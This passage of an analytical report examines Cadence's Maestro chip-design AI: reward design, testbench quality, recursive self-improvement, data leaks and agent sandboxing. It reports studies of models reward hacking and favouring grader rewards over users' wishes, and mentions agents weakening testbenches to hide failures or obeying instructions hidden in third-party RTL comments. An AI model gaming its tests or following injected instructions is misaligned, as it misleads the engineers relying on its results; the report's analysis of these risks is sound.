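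Research on general AI models also gives reason for caution. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and found much more reward hacking in the one trained with reinforcement learning. Neither study was about chips, but a chip design model has the same incentive to satisfy its tests whenever they differ from what its users want.

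Cadence is well equipped to resist these problems because it sells formal verification tools as well as simulators. It has not said which of these tools, if any, it uses in Maestro's training, or how often its checks have caught a false gain.

### Unclear specifications and borrowed tests

A tool can only check requirements that someone has stated. If the queue's specification doesn't say how soon a byte must appear after the radio requests it, a design that delivers the byte after one tick and a design that takes two are both valid. But if the reward compares outputs with a reference tick by tick, one of these designs scores 0, even though it may be the smaller one.

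Wu and colleagues designed their checks to avoid this. When the task doesn't specify the delay, their program matches the sequence of outputs and ignores the delay between them. Simulation can't determine what the customer meant, so someone still has to decide which differences to allow. People reviewed all 600 of the project's specifications and reference programs.

Good testbenches are scarce, so having the model write its own tests is a more tempting shortcut. The RTL and the tests can then contain the same mistake, as they can when ChipStack's Mental Model is wrong. During training, the false pass is also rewarded, which makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

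Zhu and colleagues replaced tests written by a language model with a program that identifies a circuit's clock and reset signals and generates random inputs by fixed rules. On clocked circuits, the program detected 62.5% more planted faults than the model-written tests. However, it needs a reference design, which a new project lacks.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write the testbenches and kept only those that known working code passed. If passing working code is the only requirement, the filter removes testbenches that are too strict but keeps any that are too lenient, including one that accepts everything. A better filter would also require each testbench to reject code with planted faults.

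*ChipMATE* (2026) uses two agents, one that writes Verilog and one that writes a reference program in Python. Neither sees the other's first attempts. A tool then compares their outputs, and the agents revise their work until they agree or run out of turns. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of an error, because both agents read the same specification and can misread it in the same way.

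### Estimates and the finished layout

During training, the area and delay figures usually come from a quick synthesis run. The final figures depend on a different tool with different settings, followed by placement and routing, so a trick that improves the training figures may have no effect on the final ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, and Genus, Cadence's commercial one. They took 178 correct designs that beat their references in the open-source flow. In Genus, only 34 were still better than the reference, while 98 matched it to within 0.1% and 46 were worse.

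This is often because Genus already makes the improvement by itself. In one case, the model rewrote a set of comparisons, which halved the number of gates in Yosys, but Genus produced the same ten gates from both versions. In another, the model replaced a hand-built multiplier with a multiplication sign. The new design's combined score for power, area and delay was 74% better than the reference in the open-source flow but 2% worse in Genus.

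Correctness carried over much better between simulators. When scored with Cadence's Xcelium simulator, a model trained with an open-source simulator solved 44.1% of test problems, and one trained with Xcelium solved 44.2%. The simulators' results did differ on individual problems. On one, Xcelium accepted all 20 answers from the Xcelium-trained model, but the open-source simulator rejected all 20 because it didn't support a language feature.

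Cadence can avoid much of the mismatch by training with the tools its customers use. This is an advantage over most academic groups, but the gains may not be large. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model with Xcelium and Genus, the average combined score on 24 small circuits improved by less than 1.5 percentage points. Genus scored the outputs of the original model and both trained models identically on 20 of the 24 circuits. This was a single training run with a small model, and larger designs may leave more room for improvement. Still, a better synthesis tool leaves less for a model to gain by rewriting RTL, so a 30% improvement in PPA would be easier to believe if it came from changes to the architecture or layout.

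Even Genus has to estimate the wires, because another tool places and routes them later, so a design that looks fast at this stage may still fail timing. Developers can run the complete process on a sample of designs to check whether the early scores predict the final ones. They would have to repeat the check as the model changes, because training pushes the model towards designs that the estimate scores too highly.

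### The cost of slow tools

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts. Chen and colleagues used 32 tasks per update and eight attempts at each, or 256 designs to score. This is manageable for small circuits. Zhang and colleagues generated and scored a batch of that size in 90 seconds by starting the tools on each answer as soon as it was ready. The same work took 115 seconds when the tools started only after the whole batch had been generated.

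Zhang and colleagues also ran Earlgrey, a complete system-on-chip design, through simulation, synthesis and an early stage of placement, which took 3.9 hours with commercial tools. At that rate, scoring 256 attempts would take about 1,000 machine-hours, and a training run of 200 updates would take about 200,000, not counting routing or signoff.

Staged rewards discourage bad designs and also save time, because a design that fails simulation never reaches synthesis. Chen and colleagues combined them with parallel runs and cut the time spent calculating rewards by 93.5%. Staged rewards save less time as the model improves and more of its designs pass.

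Developers can also set time limits, but these can distort the reward. In one batch that Zhang and colleagues tested, a ten-second limit on synthesis made nine answers ineligible for a PPA bonus, though eight of them would have finished in 18 to 34 seconds. A model trained under such a limit learns to produce circuits that the tool can process quickly, and processing speed may have little to do with how well a circuit works.

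*PRISM* (2026) uses a learned model to predict which designs are likely to improve PPA and sends only those to full synthesis. The final scores still come from the real tool, so a wrong prediction mostly means a missed good design or a wasted synthesis run. Training the designer model on the predictions themselves would be riskier, because it could learn to produce designs that the predictor scores too highly.

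Cadence's models probably get frequent rewards for RTL, tests and short scripts, and far fewer for complete layouts. The company doesn't have to buy licences for its own tools, but it still has to pay for the computers and wait for the runs to finish.

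## In what sense the system improves itself

Cadence says its platform will "continuously enhance performance through recursive self-improvement". The phrase can refer to at least five different things:

1. Repeated search. Software tries many versions of one design and keeps the best. It might test 200 layouts of the eight-byte queue and use each result to choose the next.
2. Revised skills. An agent rewrites its own instructions after a job, for example by adding a line about testing reads and writes at the same tick.
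3. Retraining on verified results. A model produces designs, tools check them, and the developer trains the model on the outcome. The better model then produces the next batch.
4. Designing a successor's training. A model chooses the tasks, data, rewards or learning method for the next model, which is work that engineers normally do.
5. The hardware loop. AI helps engineers design better chips, and developers use those chips to train better AI.

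### The usual meaning

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the goal as turning gains in an AI system into "a stronger capacity to produce subsequent gains". Repeated optimization is not enough. A program that shrinks the queue's area by 10% and then by another 5% has improved the queue, but it may be no better at shrinking the next circuit.

Favaro and Clark's stricter definition, which appears in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), reserves the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Nothing Cadence has published suggests that Maestro meets this standard. In the release published by Design & Reuse, Nvidia's Tim Costa says "we can teach agents to make better design decisions", and "we" presumably means engineers at Cadence and Nvidia.

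### What Cadence's description supports

Repeated search is the easiest to confirm, because Cadence has sold it for years. According to GamesBeat, customers have used the company's optimization and assistant software, including Cerebrus, in more than 1,000 tapeouts.

The "self-improving agent skills" in the portfolio are consistent with revised instructions. Cadence also describes capturing engineering patterns and verification strategies on one project and reapplying them on others. It has not explained whether agents, engineers or both write the revisions. AgentStack shares skills among the Super Agents, so good and bad revisions could both spread quickly. For example, an agent might notice that the queue's test passes when the test never reads and writes at the same time, and record this as good practice. Other agents could then miss the same fault in other queues.

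Retraining on verified results best fits the release as a whole, which describes "closed and verified feedback loops" between the design tools and reinforcement learning. Whether this is recursive depends on what happens after the first round of retraining, because a better model can learn from harder tasks only if someone keeps supplying them.

Published results from successive rounds would show whether each round improves the model more or less than the last. Suppose each round uses the same amount of computing and the same number of new tasks. If the model's pass rate goes from 50% to 60%, 66% and 69%, training works but its returns are shrinking. If the rate instead goes from 50% to 55%, 62% and 71%, the better models may be making each round more productive. Cadence has published only a comparison with a general-purpose model, which doesn't show how the gains change from round to round.

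Synopsys now uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" too, for a loop of designing, verifying, learning and improving, in its December 2026 post on Design & Reuse, *Making AI Smarter at Engineering*. Synopsys reports that a post-trained Nemotron model, working with its verification agent, was 11 times as token-efficient as a baseline frontier model and had an 11% better pass rate for test coverage, though this is again a single comparison. In the chip design software industry, the phrase seems to have become a name for reinforcement learning with design tools.

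Cadence does not claim that Maestro designs the training of its successor. Language models already do parts of this work elsewhere. For example, they wrote the 1.7 million exercises for Nvidia's ACE-RTL, but people designed that procedure. AI companies also report that their models speed up the companies' own research, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats as an early version of the recursive loop. Wen concludes from the research so far that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but only in limited settings and without reliable acceleration.

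Cadence doesn't claim the hardware loop for Maestro either, but the pieces exist across several companies. Nvidia uses Cadence's agents to verify its designs, developers train AI on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia contributes models to Maestro.

### The argument for a hardware loop

Some AI companies openly expect chips and models to improve each other. When OpenAI and Synopsys announced their partnership, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that by helping engineers build better chips, "we can build better AI and bring it to more people". Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, argues more broadly in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that AI progress compounds fastest when chips, models and products improve together.

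The argument has four premises:

1. AI makes chip design faster or better.
2. This puts better chips into use, or puts them into use earlier.
3. Those chips speed up the development of AI.
4. The resulting AI is better at designing chips, and the process repeats.

A weak version of this loop has existed for decades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips have long powered better chip design tools. It is unclear how strong the loop will become when AI does more of the design work.

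### Evidence from before 2026

Google's AlphaChip is the most famous and most disputed case. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their reinforcement learning system could place a chip's large blocks, such as memories, in under six hours. They judged its layouts as good as those of human engineers or better. Google used the system on its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips on which it trains its own models. By Google's account, AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks of the TPU called Trillium, with wires 6.2% shorter on average than in the engineers' versions.

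Critics questioned whether the method was better than existing ones. In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tested a version based on Google's public code. Simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, and Cadence's commercial placement tool both beat it in most of their comparisons. Igor Markov, who works at Synopsys, argued that the original paper left out important details and used weak baselines. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego group had skipped pre-training, in which the system learns from earlier chip blocks, and had used much less computing power. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023 and removed the warning the following year, after a review.

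Google's use of AlphaChip on real chips supports the first premise, but how AlphaChip compares with the best alternatives is still disputed. Shorter wires in some blocks are also weak evidence of how much faster the finished chip trains a model.

Nvidia's PrefixRL system is a less controversial example. It designed a 64-bit adder that was 25% smaller in area than an equivalent from standard design tools, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Nvidia said in 2022 that its Hopper processors contained nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. Developers have since trained many language models on Hopper, so AI-designed circuits have already helped to train later AI. But adders are a small part of such a processor, and nobody appears to have measured how much training time the AI-designed ones saved.

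AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind agent in which language models propose changes to code and programs test them. In 2025, DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit used to multiply matrices, the main operation in neural networks. Google included the change in an upcoming chip. According to DeepMind's paper, the synthesis tools had found the same saving independently, so the finished chip may have gained nothing from the rewrite. AlphaEvolve also improved software used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1% without the need to manufacture a new chip.

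### Jalapeño and the AMD circuits

The evidence from 2026 is stronger. OpenAI has working silicon of its first chip, Jalapeño, which it developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with exploring possible implementations, shortening design and verification cycles, and improving arithmetic circuits.

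OpenAI told Shan, Xie and Nanos (*OpenAI Jalapeño*, 2026) that AI assistance had reduced the area of the matrix engine by 10% and of another set of arithmetic units by 8%. If these units together filled half of the main piece of silicon (an assumed share), the saving would be 4% to 5% of its area. That would free useful space for more computing, but it is a modest gain for the chip as a whole.

OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the systems it was compared with. OpenAI attributes the gains to designing the chip, memory, network and software together, so they should not all be credited to AI-assisted design. Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison than the Blackwell systems OpenAI used.

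The effect on speed is also hard to isolate. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip went from initial design to tapeout in nine months, and that its models had accelerated parts of the work. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI developed the chip in half the typical time, but Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* found it unclear how extensively the companies had used AI. Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the design but also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team.

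OpenAI's work with AMD, published in November 2026, is better evidence that AI can improve circuits that engineers have already tuned. According to the Synopsys post, the models improved the PPA of circuit blocks for AMD's flagship graphics processor by up to 14% over heavily optimized versions. Synopsys tools checked that the new circuits did the same job, and some of the rewrites went into a design sent for manufacture.

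The headline *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) applies the 14% to the whole processor design. Synopsys describes it as the best result on individual blocks, so the gain for the complete processor is probably smaller. Ferreira also reports a claim that a year's worth of chip development took under five months.

These cases make the first premise hard to deny, at least for parts of a design. The second premise depends as much on the delays after tapeout as on the design itself.

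### How long one trip round the loop takes

Jalapeño's published dates allow a rough estimate. Shan and colleagues give the start of the project, the tapeout date and the production schedule, and OpenAI gives the nine-month design phase and the planned first deployment. The six months for making the first chips is an inference, because by late August 2026, nine months after tapeout, the team had been testing real chips for only three months.

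| Stage | Approximate dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and early work | July 2024 to February 2025 | 7 |
| Initial design to tapeout | February to November 2025 | 9 |
| Making the first chips | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 |
| Testing, revision and preparation for use | May to December 2026 | 7 |
| Increasing production | January to December 2027 | 12 |
| Total | | 41 |

The time that faster design saves depends on its share of the total:

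```
share of time saved =
    (design time / total time) × (1 − 1 / speedup)
```

If AI halved the nine-month design phase, it would save 4.5 months out of 41, or 11%. If it also halved the hiring and early work, it would save eight months in total, or 20%. Even if everything before tapeout took no time, 25 months would remain.

OpenAI may have made some of this saving already. If the design phase usually takes 18 months and the team cut it to nine, the whole project shrank from 50 months to 41, or by 18%. AI was responsible for only some of that reduction.

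*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives another reason for caution about the speedups vendors report. Agents can produce more versions of a design than the tools and engineers can check. When that happens, the number of accepted changes falls even though there are more versions.

Wang also cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects reported success with their first silicon, and 75% ran late. A faulty first chip can require another manufacturing run. At Jalapeño's pace, that could take about six months, more than the 4.5 months saved by halving the design phase. Verification agents such as ChipStack may therefore speed up the loop more by catching faults before manufacture than by writing RTL quickly.

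Design software does little to shorten the other delays. A factory builds a chip layer by layer, and a better layout doesn't make the chemical and optical steps run faster. Customers also compete for a limited supply of manufacturing, packaging and memory, so a company that finishes its design three months early may spend those months waiting for a production slot.

Physical limits restrict the designs themselves. Jalapeño's main piece of silicon is already about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so OpenAI can't make it much faster by enlarging it. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is also limited by data centre power, rather than by money or floor space.

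AI can also improve a chip's performance after manufacture by writing better software for it. OpenAI reports that, on Jalapeño, AI-written code for selected parts of one language model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. Such gains can reach users within weeks.

### From better chips to better AI

The third premise is only partly true of Jalapeño. The chip is built for inference, which means running trained models, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that it isn't designed for training new ones. It could still help with training indirectly, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts, which is inference, and because running users' requests on Jalapeño could free other chips for training.

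The size of the effect depends on how many of the chips OpenAI installs. If Jalapeño received a tenth of the company's data centre power and did 1.5 times as much work per watt as the chips it replaced, total output would rise by 5%. AI progress would probably speed up by less than that, because it also depends on ideas, data and experiments.

The record on the fourth premise is encouraging. General models have become far better at RTL since 2023, partly because developers trained them with more computing power. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that better performance on general tasks may not improve the specific activities that limit development. If factory capacity is the constraint, writing better Verilog doesn't relieve it.

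### Can the loop sustain itself?

A loop can be real without producing runaway growth. Suppose some advance makes AI development 10% more productive, and that the resulting chips return 30% of each gain as a further gain. The total is then

```
10% + 3% + 0.9% + … = 10% / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 14.3%
```

The process levels off unless each cycle improves the system at least as much as the one before. How large these improvements are in chip design is unknown.

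In 2025, the research group Forethought distinguished three feedback loops: AI improving AI software, AI improving chip technology, and AI and robots building more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

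These judgements are about a world where AI has already automated the research. Forethought's idea of chip technology also covers much more than Maestro's job, including research on manufacturing processes and the machines that factories use.

History offers some support for the 65%. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about four times while density doubled roughly 20 times, or about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. If AI researchers could keep up that rate, better chips would add research capacity faster than progress became harder. But the past gains came largely from shrinking transistors, which has become slower and more expensive, and they required enormous investment in factories.

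The loop's timing matters as much as its strength. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists better chip designs and faster chips among the possible loops, and treats the time per trip as a key quantity. At 41 months each, three trips in a row would take more than ten years. New chips can arrive more often than that because companies can overlap their projects, and OpenAI is already working on two successors to Jalapeño. But each gain still has to go through design, manufacture and installation before it can contribute to the next. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number can fit into any period, so this loop can't produce the infinite growth in finite time found in some models of an intelligence explosion.

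*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents a model, limited to software, in which AI can feed back into research by becoming cheaper to run or more capable. In the model, efficiency gains alone eventually stall because the tasks that AI cannot do hold up the rest. This distinction bears on Cadence's own figures. A fivefold gain in token efficiency would let a chip team run five times as many agents for the same money, but the team would still have to wait about six months for its first chips.

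## Where the models run and who sees the design data

To fix the eight-byte queue, an agent gives the model the specification, the RTL and part of the simulator's log, which together contain everything a rival would need to copy the queue. Where the model runs therefore determines who else could see the design.

### Why chip designers guard their data

A chip company may work on a design for a year or more before anyone outside knows about it. The specification alone can reveal what the product is, how fast it will be and roughly when it will go on sale. If a rival learns the architecture from a leak, the company can't make it secret again.

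Much of the data also belongs to other companies. Most large chips contain circuit blocks licensed from suppliers such as Arm, Synopsys and Cadence itself, and the licences limit who may see the code. Some suppliers encrypt their code, so a simulator can run it but neither engineers nor a language model can read it. If the radio next to the queue were such a block, an agent would have to work out its behaviour from the signals going in and out.

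Chip designers must also protect the factory's secrets. The factory gives them a process design kit under a secrecy agreement. The kit contains the factory's layout rules, a library of gates and models of how its transistors behave. A timing report on the queue contains some of this information, because it lists the gates on the slowest path and the delay of each one. An engineer could break the agreement by pasting an ordinary report into a public chatbot.

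Samsung restricted its employees' use of generative AI in 2023 after engineers pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. Removing names from the code first would not have protected it much, because the logic is the valuable part. An agent can rename a queue's write pointer from `wptr` to `x1`, but the model still needs the queue's logic to find a fault.

### Four places to run a model

A hosted frontier model runs on computers that its developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, owns or rents. The EDA tools and design files can stay with the customer, but every call sends the developer the text the agent has selected, and a long debugging job may send most of a block in pieces. The developer could technically train on this text, but business contracts normally forbid that unless the customer agrees. The developer may still keep the text for a time to check for misuse.

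When the models run in an EDA vendor's cloud, the design tools run there too, so complete design files, including the layout and the factory's process design kit, leave the customer's company. The vendor could train models on all of these files if the contract allowed it. The customer deals with only one company, but a break-in there could expose the whole chip design.

A customer can also rent computers from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft and install the tools and models in its own account. The files leave the customer's building, but the customer decides who can open them. If the model runs inside the account, neither the EDA vendor nor the model's developer needs to see the design, and normally only the customer can train on it. The customer still relies on the cloud company to keep the company's staff and other clients out of the account.

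In an on-premises deployment, the customer runs everything on computers it controls, so no design data has to leave and nobody else can train on it. The drawback is the cost of the hardware. A model the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra needs roughly one server with eight large GPUs. If the server costs $500,000 and lasts four years, that is $125,000 a year before electricity and staff. At $5 per million tokens, $125,000 would buy 25 billion tokens from a hosted service, enough for about 15,000 layouts of the AI accelerator in the OpenLayout study. Smaller models need much less hardware, but few design teams would run models on-premises just to save money on tokens.

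If an on-premises agent calls a hosted model for one difficult step, the text for that step leaves the company.

### Where Maestro fits

Customers can run the complete Maestro package of agents, models and EDA tools on their own infrastructure, on Cadence's cloud or on "secure public clouds", according to EconoTimes. It is unclear whether the public cloud option uses the customer's account or one that Cadence controls. Cadence had already offered some of this choice with ChipStack, whose February launch text in GamesBeat listed support for both cloud-based and on-premises models.

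Cadence's agents use Maestro together with frontier models, and most developers of frontier models don't let customers download them. Exceptions include Gemini, which Google also offers for customers' own data centres. But a customer that wants to keep all its design data in-house will usually have to give up some of the strongest models and rely on Maestro and open-weight ones. Cadence has not said whether the trials behind its 30% and 5X figures used frontier models. If they did, a fully isolated site might see smaller gains.

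The press release in Design & Reuse describes Maestro as a "Cadence-managed platform" with "customer-controlled on-premises deployment". Both can be true if Cadence supplies the updates and the customer controls the computers. A customer would still need to know what information goes back to Cadence, because a corrected line of RTL could reveal far more about a design than a count of simulation runs.

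Who sees the design data matters more for Maestro than for ordinary software because Cadence promotes Maestro as a system that keeps learning from tool results. Results that stay on a customer's premises can improve that customer's own models and skills, but not the models Cadence ships to everyone. If the results go back to Cadence, other customers, including the customer's rivals, may benefit from them.

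### Who owns a model trained on a customer's designs?

Customers can train the Maestro models further on their own designs, which could teach a model their coding style and the faults their engineers tend to make. Cadence has not published the method for this training. The method affects who can claim the resulting model and how easily anyone can separate it from the original.

One way to train the model on a customer's data is to change the model's own parameters, which mixes the customer's knowledge with Cadence's, and with Nvidia's if the base model is Nemotron. Another is LoRA, which keeps what the model learns in a separate, much smaller adapter. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million parameters. A typical adapter for it consists of two thin matrices with 131,072 parameters in total, less than 1% as many.

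A contract could easily give the customer ownership of the adapter, but the adapter is useless without the model it was made for, so a customer that stopped paying for Maestro could own a file it can't run. Adapters may also learn less than full fine-tuning, as Nvidia found with ChipNeMo.

Owning the trained model may matter less than it sounds, because the customer will have to repeat the training when Cadence moves to a new base model. The examples and tests the customer collected will still be useful, and they are probably worth more than the old parameters.

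The customer may not be allowed to train a model on everything in its files. A licence to use a supplier's processor in a chip does not necessarily include the right to train on the processor's code, and the chip manufacturer's non-disclosure agreement may not allow training on its design kit. Lawyers may have to review the training data before engineers can use it.

### Can one project's secrets reach another?

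Private designs can leak from one project to another if the same model is trained on both. In *VeriLeaky*, published in 2025, researchers fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on a public Verilog collection and some of their own proven circuits. They compared the structure of the model's output with that of their circuits, and used a formal tool to check whether the two did the same job. They found that the model had leaked some of the private designs. Disguising the code before training gave some protection but made the model worse at writing Verilog.

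Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that language models memorize more of their training text as the models get larger and as passages appear more often in the data. Chip companies reuse standard blocks across projects, so a model trained on their designs is especially likely to reproduce those blocks.

Such a leak would be particularly serious for a company like Socionext, which designs custom chips for other companies. Suppose one customer's chip uses an unusual way of sharing a queue between two radios. An engineer working for a competing customer asks the model for a queue, and the model suggests the same arrangement. File permissions would have stopped the engineer from opening the first design, but they don't cover what a model has memorized.

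The safest remedy is to train a separate adapter for each project and load it only for engineers who may see that project. Another is to leave confidential designs out of training and let the agent search for them, with the search program checking the engineer's permissions each time. To test for leaks, a company can plant an invented signal name in one project's training data and then question the model from another project. If the name appears in its answers, data has leaked, but a negative result doesn't rule out a leak.

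Agents can carry secrets from one chip project to another without any training. A skill file might record how engineers solved a problem on one chip, and AgentStack lets the Super Agents share what they learn. ChipStack's Mental Model describes a design more fully than a skill file does, so companies should protect it as carefully as the RTL.

Cadence does not appear to have said publicly who owns a customer-trained Maestro model or how it prevents leaks between projects. It may cover both in its contracts. Customers should get the answers before training starts, because removing a design from a model's parameters is much harder than deleting a file.

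### What OpenShell restricts

An agent that can run tools creates other risks. It might download an unsafe script, post an error log to a public website, or follow an instruction hidden in a comment in a third-party RTL file. Telling the agent to be careful is weak protection, because it may misinterpret that instruction or fail to follow it.

Nvidia's OpenShell, which is open-source software, puts the restrictions outside the agent. It treats the agent as untrusted and gives it access only to what it needs. Nvidia (2026) describes four components:

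- The sandbox isolates the agent and limits the files and processes it can use.
- The supervisor runs separately from the sandbox, checks outgoing requests against the rules and controls access to credentials, such as passwords.
- The gateway creates and manages sandboxes and their rules.
- The policy prover uses formal verification to check that a set of permissions stays within a limit chosen by the organization.

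For the queue, the rules could let an agent edit the RTL, read the tests without changing them, start the simulator and contact one approved model. The agent then couldn't hide the failure by weakening the testbench, or open another project's files.

OpenShell is only as strict as the rules a company writes. If those rules allow the agent to send the queue's RTL to a hosted model, the RTL still leaves the company. A sandbox also cannot remove a secret that a model has already memorized.

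Cadence has made more progress with OpenShell in ChipStack than in Maestro. Nvidia lists ChipStack as an agent that Cadence secures with OpenShell. In a June statement published by Design & Reuse, Nvidia's Tim Costa called the combination "governed autonomy". In October, Cadence was still integrating the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a broader blueprint built around the software, with Maestro. Nvidia says this architecture includes separate hardware that monitors agents and can quarantine one within milliseconds of a violation. ChipStack may therefore already run in a sandbox while the wider system is unfinished.

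### Cadence's data centre in Munich

On 21 October 2026, five days before it announced Maestro, Cadence opened what it calls Europe's first sovereign AI platform for chip and system design. "Sovereign" here means customers can keep their data and computing under European jurisdiction. Design & Reuse's *Cadence Unveils Europe's First Sovereign AI Platform* describes an upgraded data centre in Munich with Nvidia processors and Cadence's Millennium M2000 supercomputer and OnCloud service. Cadence says European customers can build and run AI systems there "entirely within the EU".

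The site is most likely to benefit customers that must keep data in Europe but can't afford a large computing centre. Cadence says it can also support startups in EuroCDP, a European chip design programme. OnCloud has certificates under ISO 27001 and ISO 27017, two information security standards, and SOC 2 Type II, for which an auditor checks a company's controls over a period of time. These concern how Cadence runs the service and don't test whether a model repeats its training data.

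The Munich site is a vendor's cloud, so complete design files can leave the customer's premises, even though they stay in Europe. Cadence is an American company, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that American providers control, even if it is stored abroad. A customer worried about this would be better protected by running the models on its own computers, or by using encryption keys that Cadence doesn't hold.

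According to the announcement, the platform includes Cadence's "Agentic AI technologies". Cadence has not confirmed that the first models will run in Munich, though it would be an obvious place to offer Maestro to European customers.

### GPT-Synopsys

GPT-Synopsys, Maestro's closest rival, handles design data very differently. Synopsys and OpenAI plan to adapt OpenAI's frontier technology for chip design and run the model on OpenAI-hosted infrastructure. OpenAI will license Synopsys' design tools to develop the model.

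The companies want the model to learn to run the tools as an expert engineer would, interpret their output and keep improving a design. This sounds similar to Cadence's use of tool feedback, although the companies don't name a training method. An engineer could give an agent a goal, such as making the queue meet its timing target, and review the result after the agent had tried several changes.

Customers will be able to buy computing, the model and tool licences as one service. This could, for example, let a team that needs 20 simulator licences for most of the year but 200 in the weeks before tapeout rent the extra 180 for those weeks. Synopsys and OpenAI will sell the service jointly and share the revenue, but they have not published prices.

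The bundle also suggests that the Synopsys tools will run on hosted computers alongside the model. If so, customers would have to send complete design files, not just the text the model reads. The announcement is not explicit about this.

Synopsys and OpenAI promise not to train the model on customer data, to encrypt the data in storage and in transit, and to let customers configure how long the service keeps it and who can access it. This encryption protects the data if someone steals a disk or intercepts a connection. But the model has to process readable text, so customers must still trust the companies' staff and internal controls.

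Companies that make AI processors have a further reason to hesitate, because OpenAI designs its own chips, including Jalapeño, and they would be giving their unreleased designs to a potential competitor. Besides a promise not to train on the data, the contract would have to keep OpenAI's chip designers from seeing it.

| | Cadence Maestro | GPT-Synopsys |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Not disclosed; Nemotron is in the portfolio | An OpenAI frontier model; version not disclosed |
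| Where it runs | Customer's premises, Cadence's cloud or public clouds | OpenAI-hosted infrastructure |
| Training on a customer's own designs | Available to customers | None announced |
| Design tools | Cadence's EDA and SDA tools | Synopsys' EDA tools |
| Availability | Select customers in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Early work with customers; no release date announced |

Because GPT-Synopsys so far offers no training on customer data, it would have to get a company's private knowledge from documents and instructions. This may make it less familiar with how the company works, but it avoids the risk that a model trained on customer data will leak information from one project into another.

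The two vendors' strategies overlap more than the table shows. Synopsys also has a post-trained Nemotron model for its verification agent, and Cadence's agents can call frontier models.

### Siemens and the startups

In 2025, Siemens introduced an AI system for its design tools that customers can run on-premises or in the cloud, which is closer to Cadence's approach. Siemens is especially strong in the last stage of design, where many chip companies use its Calibre software to check finished layouts.

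Cadence bought the startup ChipStack, but other startups remain independent. ChipAgents sells agents that write and verify RTL. Cognichip is developing its own foundation model for chip design. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence to design better chips with AI and use those chips to build better AI.

A startup with no design tools of its own has less reason to favour one vendor's tools. But it needs licences from vendors it competes with, and it can't train a model on their source code or internal manuals.

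### Control or the strongest model

The best reason to choose Maestro over a hosted model is that a company can keep its designs on its own computers, train on them and decide when to install a new version. If a supplier's contract forbids sending a block to anyone else, running the model in-house may be the only acceptable arrangement.

A company that runs its model locally to keep its design secret may not be able to use the best available model. If the local model leaves simultaneous reads and writes out of the queue's test plan when a hosted model would have included them, the company may manufacture a faulty chip. Nobody has published a comparison of Maestro with a current frontier model using the same tools, so customers can't yet judge how likely this is.

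On-premises computers are not automatically safer than the cloud. A large cloud company may have better security specialists than a small chip design company, and an employee can still copy files kept in the building.

A company could instead send questions about public standards to a hosted model and keep everything that contains RTL on its own machines. Cadence's mix of models suits this approach, but the agent must never include a private file in a question to the hosted model. Network rules, such as those in OpenShell, are a better safeguard than relying on the agent to follow this rule.

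### One vendor or several

Cadence can train its models on its own manuals, adapt the agents to those models and change the tools when the agents struggle. Customers also have one company to call when a job fails. Synopsys and OpenAI offer a similar advantage, except that two companies share the work.

Many chip companies combine tools from different vendors. A team might draw analog circuits in Cadence's Virtuoso, use Synopsys software for synthesis and check the final layout with Siemens' Calibre. An agent trained mainly on one vendor's tools would work best in only part of that process.

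Using the agents can also make it harder to leave Cadence. After two years, a customer might have a trained Maestro model, hundreds of skill files and a Mental Model of every chip, all made for Cadence's software. Synopsys and OpenAI say GPT-Synopsys will work with customers' own agent software, which would make it easier to replace the agents but not the model or the tools.

Customers can limit the problem by storing their training examples, tests and instructions in ordinary files. They would still have to retrain and retest a replacement, but wouldn't have to collect the material again.

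### Revenue and pricing

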